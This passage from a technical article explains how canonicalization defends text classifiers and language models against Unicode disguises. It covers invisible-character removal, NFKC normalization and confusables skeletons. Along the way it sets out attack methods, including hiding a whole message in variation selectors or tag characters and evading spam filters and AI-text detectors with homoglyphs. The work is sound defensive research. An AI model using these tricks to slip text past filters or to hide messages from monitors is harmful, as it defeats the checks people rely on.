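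Adding altered examples to the training data, known as data augmentation, takes fewer resources, but *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee invariance. In the typo experiments, BERT trained with data augmentation averaged only 12.2% accuracy under attack.

### The accuracy cost of merging strings

In the programming experiment, the defended network also lost about ten points on untouched programs. Strings with the same canonical form must get the same answer, even if their correct answers differ.

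Suppose a spam filter receives the sentence "Your funding is approved" 100 times. Ninety copies come from scammers who put an invisible character inside "funding", and ten are genuine notices in plain text. Without canonicalization, the filter can learn that the hidden character means spam and classify all 100 correctly. Canonicalization makes the 100 messages identical, so the filter has to treat them all the same way. If it labels them spam, it is right 90 times and blocks the ten genuine notices. No other answer does better, so its accuracy is at most 90%.

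However, if the scammers leave out the hidden character, all ninety of their messages get through and accuracy drops from 100% to 10%. If an attacker can also tamper with the genuine notices, accuracy drops to zero. Any filter that gives the two versions different answers has this weakness, and any filter that gives them the same answer gets at most 90%. So 90% is the best robust accuracy any method can achieve here.

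Wang and colleagues give the general formula. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ occurs and $\Pr(l \mid x)$ the probability that its correct label is $l$. The best accuracy after normalization is

$$\text{Acc}^* = \sum_{C} \max_{l} \sum_{x \in C} \mu(x)\,\Pr(l \mid x),$$

where the outer sum runs over the components $C$. In each component, the best choice is the label that is most often correct. The example has one component, in which "spam" adds up to 0.9 and "genuine" to 0.1.

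Letting the attacker take one more kind of step can join two components, which never raises $\text{Acc}^*$. If the two components have the same most likely label, $\text{Acc}^*$ stays the same. Many Unicode merges should meet this condition, because "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter is nearly always meant to read as "paypal". A merge is more likely to lower $\text{Acc}^*$ when both versions occur in ordinary text with different meanings. For example, merging capital I with lower-case l makes "AI" and the name "Al" identical. The surrounding words often make clear which one the writer meant, so $\text{Acc}^*$ should fall less on full sentences than on single words.

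A mail system can keep the evidence that canonicalization removes by checking the original message for hidden characters separately, and blocking the message if either that check or the model flags it. The theorem still guarantees that no disguise can get a message through if the model classifies its canonical text as spam. Telling the model that the original contained hidden characters would be less safe, because the disguised and plain versions would then reach it as different inputs and the theorem would no longer apply.

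The typo experiments show how much accuracy merging words can lose. One variant merged all words connected by a chain of shared typos. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so they were merged, and longer chains added words such as "about" that share no typo with "at". Over six language tasks, BERT's average clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 72.7%, while its robust accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 6.6% for ordinary BERT under attack. For the other variant, Jones and colleagues started with every word in its own group and merged two groups only when the gain in invariance outweighed the loss of detail. They accepted that some typos would move a word into another group. This variant was slightly less invariant than the first, but it had higher clean accuracy (76.1%) and robust accuracy (71.3%).

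The version that merges everything reached 81.4% robust accuracy against an attacker who could only shuffle each word's inner letters, which is not far below BERT's clean score. Shuffling seldom turns one English word into another, so the function had fewer words to merge. Look-alikes from other alphabets and invisible characters probably resemble shuffling more than typos in this respect, at least for English text.

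A long enough chain of invisible changes can turn any image into any other, so all images belong to one component and the canonicalizer would have to return the same image for every input. This makes the method useless for image noise. Visually similar letters can also form chains, but much shorter ones.

Merging can also reduce accuracy more than robustness requires if the attacker's steps work in only one direction. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker can turn a rare input $x$ into either of two common inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, but can't reverse either change. The rare input makes up 2% of cases and each common one 49%, and all three have different correct labels. Normalization gives all three the same label, so it is right at most 49% of the time. A classifier that labels $z_1$ and $z_2$ correctly and accepts errors on $x$ is right 98% of the time under any attack.

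Unicode changes mostly avoid this problem, because an attacker who can insert an invisible character or swap in a Cyrillic letter can also undo the change. Wang and colleagues prove that when every step is reversible in this way, the best classifier that normalizes its input has the same robust accuracy as the best classifier adversarial training could produce.

### Canonical maps in geometry

The same construction appears in work on three-dimensional shapes. A laser scanner records an object as a cloud of points, and a classifier should give a chair the same label wherever it stands and whichever way it faces. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) call the set of all versions of a point cloud $Z$ that a given group of movements can produce its orbit, the standard term, which corresponds to an equivalence class of strings. A canonical map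 $\gamma$ sends every cloud in an orbit to the same member of that orbit.

If the movements are shifts, the map can move the cloud so that its first point lies at (0, 0). Points at (2, 1), (5, 1) and (2, 3) become (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the result is the same if all three are first shifted by the same amount. For rotations in a plane, the map can turn the cloud until its first point lies on the horizontal axis.

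The paper proves that a classifier $h$ is constant on every orbit if and only if $h(Z) = h(\gamma(Z))$ for every $Z$. If $h$ is constant on orbits, it gives $Z$ and $\gamma(Z)$ the same label, because both lie in the same orbit. Conversely, if the equation holds and $Z'$ is in the orbit of $Z$, then $h(Z) = h(\gamma(Z)) = h(\gamma(Z')) = h(Z')$.

Suppose a language model has been trained so that it gives the same output for a string and all of its permitted disguises. If each string's canonical form is one of those disguises, putting a canonicalizer in front of the model would not change any of its outputs. Canonicalization therefore allows every behavior that a fully invariant model could have.

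Schuchardt and Günnemann use the map only in their proofs, but other researchers run canonicalizers on real images and shapes. According to *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026), these methods bring an input to a reference pose before prediction and need no special model design. Some have to search for the right pose, and *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* warns that a wrong or unnecessary correction can lower accuracy on images that were already aligned. A Unicode lookup table needs no search, but it can also change text that needed no correction.

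Schuchardt and Günnemann also show how to combine invariance with a guarantee for changes of limited size. If a classifier ignores rotation and provably gives the same answer for every point cloud within some distance of $Z$, the guarantee also covers every rotated version of those clouds.

Suppose a classifier's output provably stays the same when at most $d$ tokens change, as in the guarantee from *CluCERT*. If a canonicalizer processes the input first, the limit applies to the canonical strings rather than the raw ones. Adding a thousand zero-width spaces to a message and replacing one word can then count as a one-token change, if the canonicalizer deletes the spaces and the old and new words are each a single token.

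## Removing invisible characters

Deleting invisible characters is the simplest step of a canonicalizer. The program reads the string one code point at a time, drops any that belong to a fixed set $S$, and copies the rest to the output. If "pay" has a zero-width space after the a (U+0070 U+0061 U+200B U+0079), the program copies p and a, drops U+200B, and copies y.

The check for invisible characters has to run on whole code points. Java and JavaScript store text in 16-bit units, and any code point above U+FFFF takes two of them. For example, the tag character U+E0061 becomes the pair DB40 DC61, so a program that tests each unit separately never finds it.

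Write $d_S(x)$ for the string that remains, and suppose $x'$ is $x$ with any number of members of $S$ inserted anywhere. The proof that deletion cancels the insertions takes two lines:

1. The insertions add only members of $S$, so $x$ and $x'$ contain the same code points outside $S$, in the same order.
2. The output of $d_S$ is exactly those code points, so $d_S(x') = d_S(x)$.

The equation compares two cleaned strings. The original $x$ may itself contain characters in $S$, such as a soft hyphen that a publisher put in a long word, and then $d_S(x)$ differs from $x$. So the system has to clean every text, including trusted ones. If it cleans only messages from strangers, a trusted message and its disguised copy can still reach the model as different strings.

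One pass removes every member of $S$, because the program checks each code point independently. Deleting longer sequences can take more than one pass. For example, deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".

The proof also fails if the program keeps a character in some places and deletes it in others. Many emoji are sequences held together by zero-width joiners, so a programmer might keep any joiner between two emoji. An attacker can then put a joiner between two emoji that no font combines, which changes the model's input without changing the display.

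### Three ways to define the set

A programmer can write the set of characters to delete by hand. In 2002 the Network Working Group published an internet standard for preparing names before comparing them. Its list of characters to delete includes the soft hyphen, the main zero-width characters and the 16 numbered variation selectors that existed at the time. The next year Unicode added 240 more variation selectors, which the list omits.

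A program can instead look up the general category, a two-letter code that Unicode gives every code point. Format characters, which affect how software lays out or processes the text around them, have the code Cf. This saves the programmer from maintaining a list, but the categories occasionally change. Whistler (2026), who edits the documentation of Unicode's character database, notes that the zero-width space was originally in the category for spaces and later moved to Cf. A filter that removes Cf characters would miss it if it used the old data.

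Unicode also has a property that comes closer to "invisible", called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. It tells display software which characters to draw as nothing when it doesn't support them. Davis (2011) pointed readers of a mailing list to the rule behind it, which in simplified form is:

$$\text{Default-ignorable} = (\text{Cf} \cup \text{variation selectors} \cup \text{extra list}) \setminus \text{exceptions}$$

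The extra list includes the Hangul fillers, which stand in for a missing part of a Korean syllable. The exceptions are mostly format characters that need to stay visible. Whistler advises programmers to use the published list instead of rebuilding the set from this rule. The rule is easy to get wrong and may change, but the list never changes for a given version of Unicode.

The table shows where the category and the property disagree.

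| Character | Code point | Normal appearance | In Cf | Default-ignorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Tag letter a | U+E0061 | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Variation selector 16 | U+FE0F | Nothing of its own | No | Yes |
| Combining grapheme joiner | U+034F | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Hangul filler | U+3164 | Nothing, or a gap | No | Yes |
| Unassigned code point | U+FFF0 | Nothing | No | Yes |
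| Arabic year sign | U+0601 | A sign under the digits | Yes | No |
| Annotation anchor | U+FFF9 | Depends on the software | Yes | No |
| Braille blank | U+2800 | A gap | No | No |

A Cf filter misses the variation selectors because Unicode classes them as combining marks, like accents. Deleting all combining marks would also remove vowel signs that many Asian scripts need.

The filter also deletes some visible characters, such as the Arabic year sign, which extends under the digits that follow it. It deletes the annotation characters too, which separate a note from the text it explains. If a program deletes only these characters, the note runs into the sentence. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the result can be unreadable or have the opposite meaning. A program that doesn't support annotations should either keep everything or delete the note along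 with its markers.

The Braille blank is the Braille cell with no raised dots. Unicode classifies it as a symbol with its own width, so neither definition includes it. Deleting it would join words that a reader sees as separate, so it is better to treat it as a look-alike of the ordinary space and replace it with one. Hangul fillers raise a similar problem. In fonts that draw them as a gap, "pay" and "pal" with a filler between them look like two words, but deleting the filler produces "paypal".

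Unicode also reserves code points for invisible characters it may add later. The largest reserved range, U+E0000 to U+E0FFF, has 4,096 code points, of which only 337 are assigned so far (97 tag characters and 240 variation selectors). The Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property covers the whole range, so a canonicalizer that uses it will delete most future additions, but not all. In 2021 Unicode added a fourth Mongolian variation selector at U+180F, which the property didn't cover until then, so software with older Unicode data lets it through.

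The best starting point for a canonicalizer's $S$ is the default-ignorable list from a stated version of Unicode. The list includes bidirectional controls, which need a separate, earlier step because deleting them can leave letters in the wrong order. It also includes the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, which have legitimate uses in Persian, Malayalam, Sinhala and emoji. A system that keeps these two characters loses the guarantee against insertions of them.

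### The characters attackers use most

The word joiner (U+2060), the opposite of the zero-width space, prevents a line break. U+FEFF once did the same, but it is now mainly used as a byte order mark, a signature at the start of a file. A program that joins two files without removing the second file's signature leaves it in the middle of the text, so a stray U+FEFF is weak evidence of an attack.

The soft hyphen (U+00AD) marks a place where a word may break. It is invisible unless the line breaks there, in which case a hyphen usually appears. An attacker who puts one in "funding" therefore can't be sure it will stay hidden on a narrow screen. It is still useful to the attacker because ordinary web pages and documents also contain soft hyphens, so its presence alone doesn't suggest an attack.

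Each tag character's code point is that of an ASCII character plus E0000 in hexadecimal. The letter p is U+0070, so its tag character is U+E0070, and the hidden version of "pay" is U+E0070 U+E0061 U+E0079. Unicode created these characters to label the language of a text, then deprecated them when the scheme proved complicated and unnecessary. It later brought back all but one for use in emoji flags. Deleting them does little harm, though it turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into the same plain black flag.

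Unicode has 256 numbered variation selectors, as many as there are byte values. An attacker can therefore assign one selector to each byte value and hide any file or message after a single visible letter.

A variation selector changes the display only in combinations that Unicode has published. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* names three lists of these combinations, for standardized variants, emoji and Chinese characters. A filter that keeps the listed combinations and deletes every other selector is still unsafe, because the emoji list includes the ordinary digits. An attacker could add U+FE0F to each digit of an account number, and few readers would notice if their software draws the result much like a plain digit.

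### Why normalization leaves them in

Many programs already normalize their text, but this does not reliably remove invisible characters. The most aggressive of Unicode's four standard normalization forms, NFKC and NFKD, replace special versions of a character with plainer ones. For instance, NFKC turns the circled digit ① into 1 and a no-break space into an ordinary space. But it has no rule for the zero-width space (U+200B), so "pay" with one inside comes out unchanged. It also turns the Hangul filler U+3164 into a different invisible filler, U+1160.

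A related operation, NFKC_Casefold, does remove the default-ignorable characters. The Unicode Consortium recommends it as one way to ignore them when comparing identifiers, such as user names. It also removes case distinctions, which is often right for user names, but in a sentence it turns "US" into "us" and "Polish" into "polish". A program that prepares text for a language model can keep the capitals by deleting the default-ignorable characters and applying NFKC as separate steps.

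### Deleting, marking or rejecting

Security specialists often advise against deletion. Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, argued that deleting a broken piece of encoded text is more dangerous than reporting an error or substituting the replacement character �, U+FFFD. *How Many REPLACEMENT CHARACTERs?*, on hsivonen.fi, uses the standard example of a web page containing `<scr�ipt>`, where � stands for an invalid byte. Dropping the byte produces `<script>`, the tag that makes a browser run code.

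The Unicode Consortium gives similar advice about noncharacters, 66 code points that it permanently reserves for programs' internal use. A program that receives one from outside should replace it with U+FFFD instead of deleting it.

These warnings concern invalid data, but the same danger applies to invisible characters. If a program checks text before deleting characters, the deletion can form a word that was not present during the check. If the canonicalizer runs before every check, the checks examine the text with the word already joined. A spam filter deletes invisible characters so that "fun" and "ding" become "funding" again.

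Replacing each invisible character with � avoids joining the text on either side of it, but gives up most of the guarantee. "Pay" and its disguised version become "pay" and "pa�y", which are different inputs to the model. In the "paypal" example, deletion reduced 2,542 patterns of up to three insertions to one. Replacement hides which characters the attacker inserted but still shows their positions, so 120 patterns remain. Merging each run of � into a single � leaves 64 patterns, or at most $2^7 = 128$ if the attacker can insert any number of characters. A defender could run the model on all 128, but a whole sentence has far too many gaps to check every pattern.

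Rejecting any text that contains a member of $S$ gives a different guarantee. If the original contains no members of $S$, a version with insertions gets no answer, so the attacker can't obtain a wrong one. But anyone who can tamper with someone else's message can get it blocked. The system would also refuse ordinary messages that contain a soft hyphen or the Welsh flag emoji.

For short names, rejecting invisible characters works better than removing them. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* restricts default-ignorable characters in identifiers, including the two joiners since version 15.0. A system can still allow joiners under this standard, but only in contexts where they normally make a visible difference.

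A program that follows general rules for text fields still needs a separate rule for invisible characters. The RFC Editor's *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, published in 2025, recommends that fields accept a stated subset of Unicode, and it lists "problematic" code points to leave out, which are surrogates (the halves of the 16-bit pairs described above), obsolete control codes and noncharacters. A field that excludes all of these can still accept a zero-width space.

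The three treatments also differ in how much evidence of tampering they preserve. Deletion destroys the evidence, replacement with � shows where the characters were, and rejection allows the intact message to go to an investigator. A system that deletes characters can keep a record of what it removed. The record should give the number of each kind of character, since one soft hyphen means very little and 400 tag characters almost certainly mean a hidden message. The model must not receive this record, but human moderators can see both the record and a visible symbol for each invisible character, as in the "Show Hidden" mode that the Unicode Consortium describes.

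### What current libraries delete

Project Navi's *navi-sanitize*, a Python library for cleaning untrusted text, deletes invisible characters and logs a warning with the number it removed. It uses only Python's standard library, which can look up a character's general category but has no function for Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. A library with this restriction has to include its own table to cover invisible characters outside the Cf category, and *navi-sanitize* publishes one.

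*disarm*, a Rust library that also works from Python and Ruby, has separate operations for direction controls, zero-width characters, control characters and other invisible characters. According to its documentation, the library removes "the format characters it enumerates", but the developers do not promise that it stops any class of attack.

Other software takes the set from Unicode's data. Servo's *DefaultIgnorableCodePoint* documents a Rust library's test for the property. Its first example is a Mongolian variation selector that a Cf filter would miss. BERT's standard tokenizer, which made three of the models in *Bad Characters* immune to invisible characters, uses the general category instead. It deletes the Arabic year sign and keeps the Hangul filler, so the models' immunity probably depended on which characters the researchers inserted.

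If a library handles each code point separately, a programmer can find its actual $S$ by testing it instead of relying on the documentation. A short program inserts each possible code point into "pay", runs the library on the result, and records the code points for which the output is "pay". This takes 1,112,064 tests, excluding surrogates, which can't occur in valid text. Comparing the recorded code points with the default-ignorable list shows which default-ignorable code points the library fails to remove.

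## Mapping look-alike characters to one form

A canonicalizer has to replace a homoglyph rather than delete it, since dropping the Cyrillic а from "pаy" would leave "py". It therefore needs a table that maps each homoglyph to the letter it imitates. Unicode publishes two sets of data that could supply this table, but neither fits text that a model will read. Its normalization forms merge too little, because they cover only different encodings and special versions of the same character. Its confusables file lists characters that people mistake for one another, and using it would merge too much.

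### The four normalization forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings, such as the two encodings of ü, represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers versions of a character that may look or behave differently, such as the superscript ⁵ and the ordinary 5.

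NFD (D for decomposition) uses only canonical equivalence. It splits each character into its parts as far as possible, so Å becomes A followed by a combining ring. It then sorts the marks on each letter. A q with one dot above and one below looks the same whichever dot comes first in the string, but NFD always puts the lower dot first.

NFC (C for composition) does all of this and then rejoins letters and marks wherever Unicode has a suitable single character, so A and the ring become Å.

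NFKD and NFKC (K for compatibility) work the same way but also split compatibility characters. For example, NFKD turns the single character ﬁ into f and i. NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) followed by a combining dot below into an ordinary s followed by the same dot, then joins the s and the dot into the single character ṣ.

| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Å (U+00C5) | A, then a ring (U+030A) | No change | A, then a ring | No change |
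| 𝔗 (U+1D517) | No change | No change | Plain T | Plain T |
| ſ with dot below (U+017F U+0323) | No change | No change | s, then a dot below | The single character ṣ (U+1E63) |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The first three rows come from *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for checking automatic transcriptions.

NFC changes almost nothing in English text, because it leaves all ASCII and Latin-1 characters unchanged. It also merges a few look-alikes, such as the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega. The program has to apply NFC to the finished string, because joining two normalized pieces can produce a string that is not in NFC, such as when one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining accent.

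### What NFKC merges and what it leaves apart

NFKC converts two common disguises, fullwidth letters and mathematical letters, to plain letters. Fullwidth letters exist to match the width of East Asian characters, and mathematical letters let a formula use a bold or script letter as a separate symbol. Both "ｐａｙ" (U+FF50 U+FF41 U+FF59) and "𝐩𝐚𝐲" (U+1D429 U+1D41A U+1D432) become "pay".

The mathematical alphabets include sans-serif letters that can pass for ordinary text in a sans-serif font. A check for mixed scripts doesn't catch them, because Unicode doesn't assign these letters to any particular script. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the word "Circle" written with an ordinary C and five mathematical letters, which counts as single-script.

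Normalization doesn't change Cyrillic а to Latin a because Unicode treats them as separate letters from different alphabets, regardless of how they look. Later versions of Unicode can't change this, because the Consortium has guaranteed since version 4.1 that normalizing a string of already assigned characters will always give the same result.

NFKC also damages some legitimate text. It turns "10⁵" into "105" and "1¼ cups" into "11⁄4 cups". The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting everything to upper or lower case. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on preparing text collections for linguists, calls both forms "destructive" but still adopts NFKC, partly because the collection's metadata can record what the original contained.

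"105" is probably acceptable in a spam filter, but it isn't in a model that answers arithmetic questions. Developers of such a model would do better to apply NFC and put the fullwidth and mathematical letters in their own replacement table.

### How Unicode computes a skeleton

Unicode's confusables data map characters by appearance. Each line of the file, confusables.txt, gives a source character and its replacement, which the standard calls a prototype. For example, the line "0441 ; 0063" maps Cyrillic с to Latin c. A prototype can be longer than one character, as when œ becomes "oe". A character not listed as a source is its own prototype.

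Version 18.0.0 of the standard, from August 2026, uses this file in a function called internalSkeleton:

$$\text{internalSkeleton}(x) = \text{NFD}\big(p(d(\text{NFD}(x)))\big)$$

Here $d$ deletes default-ignorable characters, as in the previous section, and $p$ replaces each remaining character with its prototype. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the Latin word "scope" and its look-alike "ѕсоре", written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

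| Step | Latin "scope" | Cyrillic "ѕсоре" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0073 0063 006F 0070 0065 | 0455 0441 043E 0440 0435 |
| 1. Apply NFD | No change | No change |
| 2. Delete default-ignorable characters | No change | No change |
| 3. Replace with prototypes | 0073 0063 006F 0070 0065 | 0073 0063 006F 0070 0065 |
| 4. Apply NFD again | No change | No change |

The two results are identical, so the strings count as confusable. A test for mixed scripts would have passed both strings, as it did the fake Apple domain of 2017.

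Only the third step changes anything here, but the others matter for different strings. The second step would remove a zero-width space inserted anywhere in either word. The first step lets a short table handle accented letters. NFD splits Cyrillic ё into е and two dots, and the table replaces the е, so the result matches a decomposed Latin ë without the table needing an entry for ё. The last step restores the order of the marks, which a replacement can disturb. For example, the table replaces the Hebrew sin dot with the general combining dot above, which NFD sorts into a different position when a letter carries several marks.

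The complete procedure, bidiSkeleton, first arranges the characters in display order, which matters for text that contains Hebrew or Arabic.

### Where the confusables data come from

Much of the data came from comparing characters within fonts. Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters that had identical glyphs in the same font, and Mark Davis later did the same for the fonts on Windows and the Macintosh. Volunteers at Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies contributed further lists, some written by native speakers of the relevant languages. More candidates came from Unicode's compatibility mappings.

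The editors then compared the candidates in common fonts, mainly those that operating systems use for menus and address bars, and discarded pairs that always looked different at ordinary sizes. They focused on characters that can appear in names, so coverage of other characters is less complete. The Unicode Consortium says the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia still need special attention.

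Finally, the editors closed the data under transitivity. If X is confusable with Y, and Y with Z, then X counts as confusable with Z. For instance, the Coptic letter ⲥ is grouped with Latin c because both are confusable with the Greek symbol ϲ. The resulting groups correspond to the components in the graph of attacks.

Resemblance isn't transitive, so the closure pairs some characters that don't look alike. The Turkish dotless ı and the ordinary i look different on their own but the same under an acute accent, so the table merges them everywhere. The Consortium considered avoiding this by measuring how close each pair looks, but judged that it would take much more computation and better data.

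With closed data, one pass through the table should be enough, and computing the skeleton of a skeleton should change nothing. This property, idempotence, sometimes failed in versions before 7.0. Suppose a table sent ⲥ to ϲ and ϲ to c. A single pass would turn ⲥ into ϲ but not into c, so ⲥ and c would get different skeletons even though the table links them. The Consortium attributes the faults to "production problems" and strongly advises moving to version 8.0 or later.

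### Why skeletons make poor reading

The Unicode Consortium writes that its mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". A skeleton may mix scripts in a way that makes it unsuitable for display, and the skeleton of a valid user name may not be a valid user name. The data can also change between versions, so the Consortium likens a skeleton to a hash code, which a program computes only for comparison and never displays.

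The warning is about names. A spam filter doesn't display its input or register it as an account name, so the objections about display and validity don't apply. Changes to the mapping data also matter less, because a developer can keep using one version of the file.

Skeletons are also a bad input for a language model because they damage ordinary English. The file maps the digit 1 to l, the digit 0 to capital O, capital I to l, and m to the two letters rn, so "Pay 100 to Jim" becomes "Pay lOO to Jirn". Text like this is rare in a model's training data, and the tokenizer will split "Jirn" and "lOO" into unfamiliar pieces. The model still gives the same answer to every disguised version of the message, but it is answering the garbled text.

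Some of the damage can't be repaired. "Modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern", so the model can tell them apart only from the surrounding words. A product code that contains both 1 and I has the same problem, and there may be no surrounding words to help.

### Using the skeleton only for comparison

The skeleton works well for comparing strings, as its designers intended. Chromium computes the skeleton of a domain name and compares it with those of well-known sites. The Go library go.mau.fi/util's *Package confusable* can return a cryptographic hash of a skeleton, which is useful only for comparison. In both cases the original string is unchanged, and the skeleton is used only to decide whether to flag it.

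A filter built on a list of forbidden words can get the full guarantee by converting both the list and each incoming message to skeletons before looking for matches. The filter then treats every disguise that shares a skeleton with "funding" exactly like the plain word. Some harmless words will match too. The chat server Ergo, which uses skeletons to stop people from imitating each other's nicknames, leaves out the rule for m because it caused too many false matches.

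Free text for a language model is harder, because there is no list of protected strings to compare it with. A program could look up each word's skeleton in a dictionary and pass the model the dictionary spelling, which would turn "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters back into "paypal". But if someone writes "modem" with a Cyrillic о, the skeleton matches both "modem" and "modern". If the program always picks "modern" and leaves correctly spelled words alone, it changes the disguised "modem" to "modern" but keeps the plain one as "modem", so the guarantee fails for that word.

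### Retraining on the rewritten text

A model trained on skeletons will get used to spellings like "Jirn". Researchers at Facebook and New York University tried something close to this before the current generation of language models. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) set out to detect posts that beg for likes and shares. They built a step called Unicode Canonicalization from version 8.0.0 of the confusables file and trained their word representations on posts that had passed through it. They also added 38 character combinations that people use to draw a single letter, such as `/\` for A and `()` for o. The second would turn the programming command `print()` into `printo`, which hardly matters on Facebook but would be a serious problem for a coding assistant.

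Retraining can't separate "modem" from "modern", because the mapping gives both words the same form before training starts. It also ties the model to one version of the file. If the next version maps a character to a different prototype, the developer has to keep the old version or accept inputs that the model was not trained on. A company that rents access to another company's language model usually can't retrain it from scratch.

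Retraining may be unnecessary with a milder canonicalizer. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalizing text during use but not training worked best. With 1% of human-written texts wrongly flagged, the detector caught 96.57% of machine-written texts after training on raw text and 94.52% after training on normalized text. In a sample of 1,892 training texts, normalization had turned 669 into exact duplicates of others, so the detector lost those examples of attacks.

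That result doesn't extend to skeletons. The detector's pipeline replaces Cyrillic, Greek and decorated letters but, unlike a skeleton, leaves a plain m unchanged, so most of the text the detector receives during use still resembles its training data. If a model were trained on raw text and then given skeletons, almost every sentence would contain unusual spellings.

### Small tables

The remaining option is to choose the replacements individually. A table for English text can replace Cyrillic а with a and leave every ASCII character unchanged, so "Pay 100 to Jim" stays the same.

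The replacements have to be based on appearance. Many programmers already use libraries such as unidecode to convert foreign letters to ASCII, but these go by sound. The translit library maps by appearance, and its documentation, *Adversarial-Text Defense*, points out that Cyrillic р sounds like r. A phonetic library therefore turns "раypal" into "raypal". translit covers every individual character in the confusables file whose prototype is a basic Latin letter, but it does not try to merge the two-letter sequence "rn" with m.

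Published tables vary widely in size. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, started from the full confusables.txt file and kept only single characters that resemble a Latin letter or digit and that NFKC doesn't already convert. A mailing list run by IANA, which keeps the internet's registries of names and numbers, includes a short table of homoglyphs from different scripts. The smallest table is in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), and was written by hand to clean the input of AI-text detectors.

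| Table | Entries | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| confusables.txt, Unicode 16.0 | About 6,565 | Confusables from all scripts |
| Part of the file used by Shill and Nandi | 1,861 | Entries with an ASCII replacement |
| paultendo, unfiltered | About 1,400 | Single characters that resemble a Latin letter or digit |
| paultendo, filtered | 613 | The same, minus those that NFKC handles, plus 8 additions |
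| IANA mailing list | 137 | Homoglyphs from different scripts |
| Shill and Nandi, by hand | 47 | 26 Cyrillic characters, 19 Greek and 2 others |

The Consortium also publishes a stricter file, intentional.txt, which lists characters that a type designer would probably draw identically on purpose. It is a sensible starting point for a small table.

The 47 pairs include all five letters of "ѕсоре" and the Cyrillic р, а and у from the "paypal" example. Shill and Nandi compared the 47 pairs with the 1,861 on two collections of human- and machine-written English, RAID and DetectRL, each with 2,160 unaltered source texts.

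| Measure | 47 pairs | 1,861 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters restored, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Substituted characters restored, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Untouched texts altered, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Untouched texts altered, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more human texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Shill and Nandi's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a larger table is worse. The small table covers the letters that RAID's attack program uses, so its 99.3% result was close to guaranteed. DetectRL's attack uses other characters, and the small table missed more than a third of them. An attacker who can read the table will also choose characters it doesn't cover.

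The last row also makes the larger table look slightly worse than it is. The 1,861-pair version seems to have collapsed repeated spaces too, because it undid an attack that adds spaces, while the plain 47-pair version mostly didn't. Adding space collapsing to the 47-pair table made one of the same four detectors flag more human texts. The larger table itself probably caused the increases in the other three.

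However, the comparison leaves out the worst effects of a real skeleton. Nearly every English text of 30 words or more contains an m, so applying the whole file would have altered almost all of the untouched texts rather than 15.3%. The tested version must have left ordinary ASCII letters alone. It probably altered mostly punctuation, such as curly quotation marks.

A guarantee should be measured by the share of texts restored exactly, not the share of characters, because one surviving Cyrillic letter gives the model a different input. On RAID, the small table restored 99.3% of the substituted characters but only 31% of the attacked texts exactly, mainly because it has no entry for the Cyrillic capital І (U+0406). Adding that entry would restore many of the remaining texts. A developer should therefore test a table by comparing whole strings after canonicalization and examining every mismatch.

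Another way to limit the damage is to replace letters only in suspicious places. The sanitizer in *Antares-Smaug* (2026) replaces Cyrillic look-alikes only inside Latin-script words, and it left a model's accuracy unchanged on 566 untampered test items. This result is reassuring but expected, since ordinary English words rarely contain Cyrillic letters.

Mapping Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin only in words that contain at least one Latin letter narrows the guarantee. Each letter of "scope" has a Latin and a Cyrillic version, which gives 32 spellings. The rule turns 31 of them into "scope" but leaves the all-Cyrillic one unchanged. Applying the mapping to every word would merge all 32, but it would also rewrite genuine Russian words.

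### Where NFKC and the confusables file disagree

NFKC and the confusables data map some characters to different targets, so a canonicalizer that uses both has to handle these conflicts. Among entries that map to a Latin letter or digit, paultendo found 31 such characters in the Unicode 16.0 data.

| Characters | Number | NFKC gives | The confusables file gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ) | 1 | s | f |
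| Styled capital I, such as 𝐈 | 16 | I | l |
| Styled zero, such as 𝟎 | 7 | 0 | O |
| Styled one, such as 𝟏 | 7 | 1 | l |

The long s (ſ), which eighteenth-century printers used in words such as "Congreſs", is a form of s that looks like an f. NFKC maps it to s and Unicode's confusables list maps it to f, and each mapping is right for its own purpose. The mapping to f is correct when a program only needs to know whether two names look alike. paultendo at first called the confusables entries wrong, then changed his mind in a second article, *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*. That article surveyed about a dozen systems that detect confusable names and found none that runs NFKC as part of the lookup. Most follow the standard and use NFD. The Rust compiler uses NFC, because mathematicians want to keep symbols such as π and its variant ϖ apart.

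For text on its way to a model, s is the better answer. "Teſt" means "test", and the confusables file would make it "teft".

With the complete file, the other 30 disagreements don't change the final result. NFKC turns 𝐈 into I, which the file then maps to l, the same character it maps 𝐈 to directly. The styled digits also end up as the same characters with or without NFKC.

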